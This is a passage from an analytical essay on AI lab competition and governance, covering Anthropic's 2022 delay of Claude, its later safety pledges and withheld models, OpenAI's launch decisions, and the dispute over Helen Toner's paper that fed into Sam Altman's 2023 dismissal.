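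An email that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman makes the Reuters account easier to believe. On October 1, 2022, Altman wrote to OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do so before Stability AI or anyone else did (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. Although the email is about a different product, it shows that six weeks before the reported order Altman already saw an early release as a way to hold back rivals.

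If Reuters is right, Amodei's claim that the world gained a few months is true only in comparison with Anthropic launching Claude in the summer of 2022, which might have started the chatbot boom three to six months earlier. If OpenAI had never heard of Claude, it might have kept to its March plan, and the boom would have begun three or four months later than it did.

OpenAI seems to have learned from rumors that Claude existed, but not that Anthropic meant to wait. A public promise to hold Claude back until someone else released a comparable product might have removed OpenAI's reason to hurry, but Altman might also have concluded that he had no immediate competitor. An earlier experiment that Quek describes gives some grounds for pessimism. Participants to whom he had assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs to show it, but recipients of the signal were no more likely to give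 way than those who received none.

The Reuters account weakens the contrast in the CSET passage, in which ChatGPT spurred others to cut corners while Anthropic showed restraint. Anthropic delayed Claude's release, but building Claude was apparently enough to make OpenAI rush its own launch. OpenAI is still responsible for that launch. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner did not have this reporting when they published in October 2023.

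### Later delays and pledges

If the delay revealed something lasting about Anthropic, the company's later conduct should show similar restraint. In the March 2023 statement, Anthropic also said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. It published the first version of such a policy that September. The policy was a much better signal than the delay in one respect, because it committed the company in advance.

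In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would hold back a potentially catastrophic model, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The revised policy promises delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic judges whether it has such a lead, so outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken the promise. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that all the AI labs had given in to their incentives, and that Anthropic was perhaps the most striking case because it had talked so much about safety. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, points out that the company later raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's and filed to go public.

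The new pledge is weaker than the 2023 policy but very close to what Anthropic did in 2022. Anthropic held Claude back while it thought it was ahead and released it when the gap had narrowed. The delay was a fairly good guide to what came later if taken as evidence that Anthropic would rather not go first, but a poor one if taken to mean that it would stay out of a race.

Around the time it revised the pledge, Anthropic also lost a customer by refusing to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department responded by cutting its use of Claude and labeling the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Unlike the 2022 delay, Anthropic's refusal was public, and people rewarded the company by downloading Claude, which rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts within days.

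The closest parallel to 2022 came on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. *The Deferral Trap* attributes the decision to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected technology companies access so that they could strengthen their defenses before less careful developers had similar models. Unlike in 2022, outsiders knew about the restraint from the start. But announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* raises the problem that perverse incentives can change a signal's meaning over time, and by 2026 Anthropic had seen how much goodwill a delay could earn.

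Anthropic's lead in this area was again short. By June, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, was naming OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alongside Claude Mythos as a model whose cyber capabilities China might replicate. Anthropic had meanwhile released a model called Fable to the public, and the Trump administration wanted it taken offline because its safeguards could be bypassed. According to Zvi's *AI #173*, Amodei tried to explain why he thought this was unnecessary. Zvi thought the complaint was technically weak, since other models could easily find the same software flaws. This resembles Anthropic's reasoning in March 2023 that a release does less harm when comparable systems are already available.

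Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI halted some model work and slowed the release of its Astra model, after failing to rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of risk in OpenAI's own safety framework. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that the safeguards in a 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Based on the events of 2022, most people would probably have expected Anthropic to pause first. Anthropic may have had better safeguards, and OpenAI may have had less to lose by pausing than it appeared. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort but argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without one.

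Toner, who had long since left OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause as a positive sign. According to Axios, she argued that pacing means labs giving themselves "enough time", rather than a fixed delay, to meet reasonable safety bars, whether by choice or because they have to. This test is more demanding than the one in the 2023 passage, which credited Anthropic for what it gave up by waiting but did not address what standard Claude had to meet before its release.

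## How did OpenAI, its board and commentators respond?

The paper caused trouble inside OpenAI but no public scandal when it came out in October 2023. OpenAI's board had shrunk from nine members to six that year and could not agree on how to fill the three empty seats. Three of the six were founders: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were independent directors: Toner, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora, and Tasha McCauley, who had worked on AI policy. If Toner had left and nobody had replaced her, the founders would have held three of the five seats.

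### Altman's complaint and Toner's apology

The New York Times interviewed more than 25 people for its story on the crisis, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. According to the story, Altman called Toner and told her the paper "could cause problems". He was especially displeased because the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, had begun investigating how OpenAI collected data. Toner replied that the paper was merely academic and offered to write an apology to the board. Altman accepted, but later emailed OpenAI's executives that he had reprimanded her and did not feel the two of them were "on the same page on the damage of all this".

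According to The Wall Street Journal, Toner told the board that she wished she had phrased things better, and that she had been writing for an academic audience and had not expected a wider one. Some executives told her that everything about OpenAI ends up in the press. She was apologizing for the wording and for not foreseeing how people would read it, not for the comparison itself.

Altman had some reason to worry, because a critical sentence is more useful to a regulator or an opposing lawyer if a sitting director wrote it. But the FTC was asking about data, while the sentence about corner-cutting concerned safety reviews at other companies, and the Times did not report that the paper had harmed OpenAI in the investigation. The passage became widely known only after the board dismissed Altman and newspapers began quoting it.

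### The calls to other directors

Altman then spoke to other directors about Toner's seat. People with knowledge of the conversations told the Times that he said McCauley wanted Toner off the board. When directors asked McCauley about this, she called it "absolutely false". Time magazine's sources similarly said that Altman told one director that another thought Toner should go immediately. A person familiar with the board's discussions told The New Yorker that Altman had played directors off against each other by lying about what others thought, and that this kind of thing had gone on for years.

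OpenAI disputed this account. A spokesperson told the Times that it "significantly differs from Sam's recollection" and that the company looked forward to an independent review. A person familiar with Altman's view told The New Yorker that Altman admitted having been "ham-fisted" in trying to get a director removed, but denied trying to manipulate the board. This does not settle what he said while trying to remove her.

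In 2025 the Journal's Keach Hagey reported that Altman had told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave because of the paper. The blogger Zvi, who summarized Hagey's article in *OpenAI #12*, thinks this alone required the board to fire Altman. He argues that a chief executive who lies to directors about each other to gain control of a board should not keep the job.

Zvi's principle is sound, but it applies only to lies, and a false statement is not always a lie. McCauley knew what she had said about Toner, so her denial is good evidence that the claim was wrong. It doesn't show that Altman knew it was wrong, since he could have misread something she told him. The directors apparently didn't ask him. According to Field and Lopatto's live blog of a later trial for The Verge, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (2026), neither Altman nor Brockman had a chance to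 give his side before the board acted. Still, an innocent mistake is harder to believe when it helps the person who makes it, and the directors had other complaints about Altman's candor.

Shivon Zilis, who had left the board earlier in 2023, testified that she was most troubled that the firm OpenAI hired for the independent review had not told the public what really happened, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported on the same live blog. Zilis was not a neutral witness, since she is the mother of four of Elon Musk's children and Musk was suing OpenAI.

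### What the witnesses said under oath

Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission. It had little to do with the paper, but it led several people involved in the dispute to testify under oath.

At Sutskever's deposition on October 1, 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked what he remembered of the article. He recalled that it praised Anthropic, but not the nature of its criticism. He had found it "a strange article" and a strange thing for Toner to do. When Eddy asked whether it was appropriate for a board member, he said it was "not far from obviously inappropriate". He and Altman had discussed asking Toner to leave, and he had expressed support for the idea "at least at one point".

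Sutskever had some reason to be kind to OpenAI, because he still had a financial interest in the company and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. But in the same deposition he confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and that he had thought they should fire Altman. His opinion of the paper is probably sincere, since a witness protecting Altman would not have been so frank. His dislike of the paper was also compatible with distrust of Altman, whom he voted to dismiss.

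He did not say when he began to support removing Toner. It is therefore unclear whether Altman's false claim that McCauley wanted her removed persuaded him for a while, or whether he already held that view.

McCauley's deposition is more direct about the paper's aftermath. Heath (2026), in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes an exchange in which a lawyer lists six incidents and asks whether each contributed to the decision to fire Altman. One is his "misrepresentation" that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board. She answers yes. The wording was the lawyer's, but McCauley accepted it under oath. The other five were:

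- Altman's foot-dragging over adding an AI safety expert to the board
- his claim that OpenAI's safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4
- his failure to disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that had gone ahead without the safety board's review
- his failure to tell the board about ChatGPT before its release
- his claim that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review.

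At the trial in May 2026, the jury watched video testimony from Toner. She said that Altman's firing had "no one single cause" and that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Field and Lopatto took the testimony to mean that he was fired mainly for his lack of candor about an OpenAI investment fund, and then mentioned "some drama about Toner's paper".

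Altman testified that he believed he was honest and trustworthy. About the firing, he said "I feel badly for the misunderstandings" with the board, according to Lopatto and Field's live blog (2026). The word "misunderstandings" fits his earlier defense that he had handled things clumsily but deceived nobody. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, but the jury was deciding Musk's claims, not whether Altman had told Sutskever the truth about McCauley.

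### How much does the paper explain Altman's dismissal?

Time's sources said the episode involving the paper was one of several incidents that convinced four directors they could not supervise OpenAI if they could not trust Altman, but that it did not prompt the decision to fire him. Early coverage had made it easy to think that the paper led to the firing. A reader commenting on Zvi's *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* objected that the Times had implied this without saying it, and Time's account supports the objection.

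Toner described a similar sequence in May 2024. She said that after the paper came out, Altman began lying to other directors to push her off the board, when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Toner has an interest in this version, because it makes the dismissal look less like revenge for a personal quarrel. But Sutskever, who had no such interest and disliked the paper, testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had been waiting until the board's majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after the departures of 2023.

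His testimony also counts against a theory that circulated online soon after the firing. Two days before it, executives had discussed how to distance OpenAI from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and takes the dangers of AI seriously. Toner had ties to the movement, and Sutskever was in the Slack channel where the executives were talking. According to the theory, he turned on Altman when he saw the discussion and realized the real reason for the campaign against her. The discussion may have annoyed him, but he had wanted Altman gone for much longer.

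Toner also testified about an earlier attempt to remove a director. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that D'Angelo seemed to need to step down. D'Angelo's company offered Poe, a product that used models from several developers. The board's test for an unacceptable conflict was close involvement with a company training advanced language models that would compete with OpenAI's, and Toner thought D'Angelo's situation didn't meet it. At her urging, Altman agreed to talk to D'Angelo first. She later learned that Altman's only stated complaint about Poe was that it used Anthropic's models. If her account is right, the board had already seen Altman try to remove an independent director on weak grounds, in a dispute that also concerned Anthropic.

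The board would probably have tried to dismiss Altman even if Toner had never written the paper, though perhaps not that November. The wording of the passage had very little influence on the decision. Dismissal needed four votes out of six, and exactly four directors wanted it. Without Toner they would have had three out of five, a majority they would lose if one of them changed their mind. Altman's attempt to remove her therefore gave the others a reason to act quickly and another reason to distrust him.

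### May a director praise a rival?

At an ordinary company, a director who published a comparison that favored a competitor would be in trouble. Directors owe the company loyalty and usually raise complaints in the boardroom, partly because outsiders assume directors know more than they can say. Sutskever's reaction shows that Altman's allies were not the only people who held this view.

Unlike an ordinary company's board, however, OpenAI's belonged to a nonprofit and was responsible for its mission to benefit humanity. If Toner believed a rival had handled a release more responsibly, saying so could serve that mission even if it hurt sales. This is a good reason to let directors criticize OpenAI, but a weaker reason for Toner to do it without warning her colleagues. She could have shown them the passage before publication and still refused to change it.

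OpenAI's lawyer hinted at a more personal objection when she questioned Sutskever. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker associated with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Amodei runs Anthropic with her brother Dario. Sutskever also testified that on the weekend after the firing, Anthropic and the board briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. He did not know which side had approached the other. He recalled that Toner was the most supportive director, and that Anthropic was excited but worried about practical obstacles. Toner testified that a merger was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

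None of this shows that she wrote the passage to help Anthropic. By that weekend OpenAI's executives were threatening to leave, and a director might have considered options that would have seemed absurd in October. The talks do suggest that her good opinion of Anthropic was sincere, but readers of the paper could have guessed that. They needed a mention of her board seat beside the comparison to decide how much to discount it.

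There is also little sign that Toner used inside information. The passage gives only what was "presumably" OpenAI's reason for not testing ChatGPT as thoroughly as GPT-4. The board had no advance notice of the launch, which would explain why a director would use that word. Toner says she found out about ChatGPT on Twitter.

### Does academic independence settle it?

Toner's job at Georgetown gave her a strong claim to publish her views. If directors with research posts had to clear their work with the companies they oversee, those companies could influence the research that policymakers rely on. Margaret Mitchell, whose work on model cards had influenced OpenAI's system card, feared that Altman's return would discourage people inside AI companies from speaking out. Her concern was about the dismissal in general, but it also applies to the reprimand.

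But independence protects the right to publish and doesn't oblige a board to keep the author. A judge may write a newspaper column and still have to withdraw from a case because of it. Toner's description of her audience as academic is also not fully convincing, because she was writing for policymakers, some of whom might regulate OpenAI. She had warned them about unintentional signals, and a director's praise for a competitor was a fairly predictable example of one.

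### Was the passage advice, and was it fair?

Press accounts usually described the passage as praise. The Times wrote that Toner and her co-authors had praised Anthropic for delaying a product. That reading is natural, but calling a signal credible doesn't mean approving of it, since the standard examples of credible signals include threats of war. "Decoding Intentions" did not tell other companies to wait, and a reader could accept its argument while thinking that OpenAI was right to release ChatGPT.

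The defense is less convincing when applied to the passage's tone. Most readers would think the authors had a preference, so Altman had reason to expect the passage to give many people a worse opinion of OpenAI.

Some of the unfairness came from later retellings. The New Yorker wrote that the paper seemingly criticized OpenAI for "stoking the flames of AI hype", although the paper used that phrase to describe what Anthropic hoped to avoid. The paper itself was also unfair, because it compared a document from OpenAI with a delay by Anthropic even though OpenAI had also held back GPT-4 for about seven months. A fairer version would have compared the two delays and what each company gave up.

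The Times article does not quote Imbrie, Daniels or anyone from Anthropic on the dispute. Coverage focused on Toner because she was the author with a vote on OpenAI's board. By May 2024 she was less hopeful about what companies can show through voluntary restraint. In an essay for The Economist, she and McCauley wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and argued, without making an exception for Anthropic, that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself.
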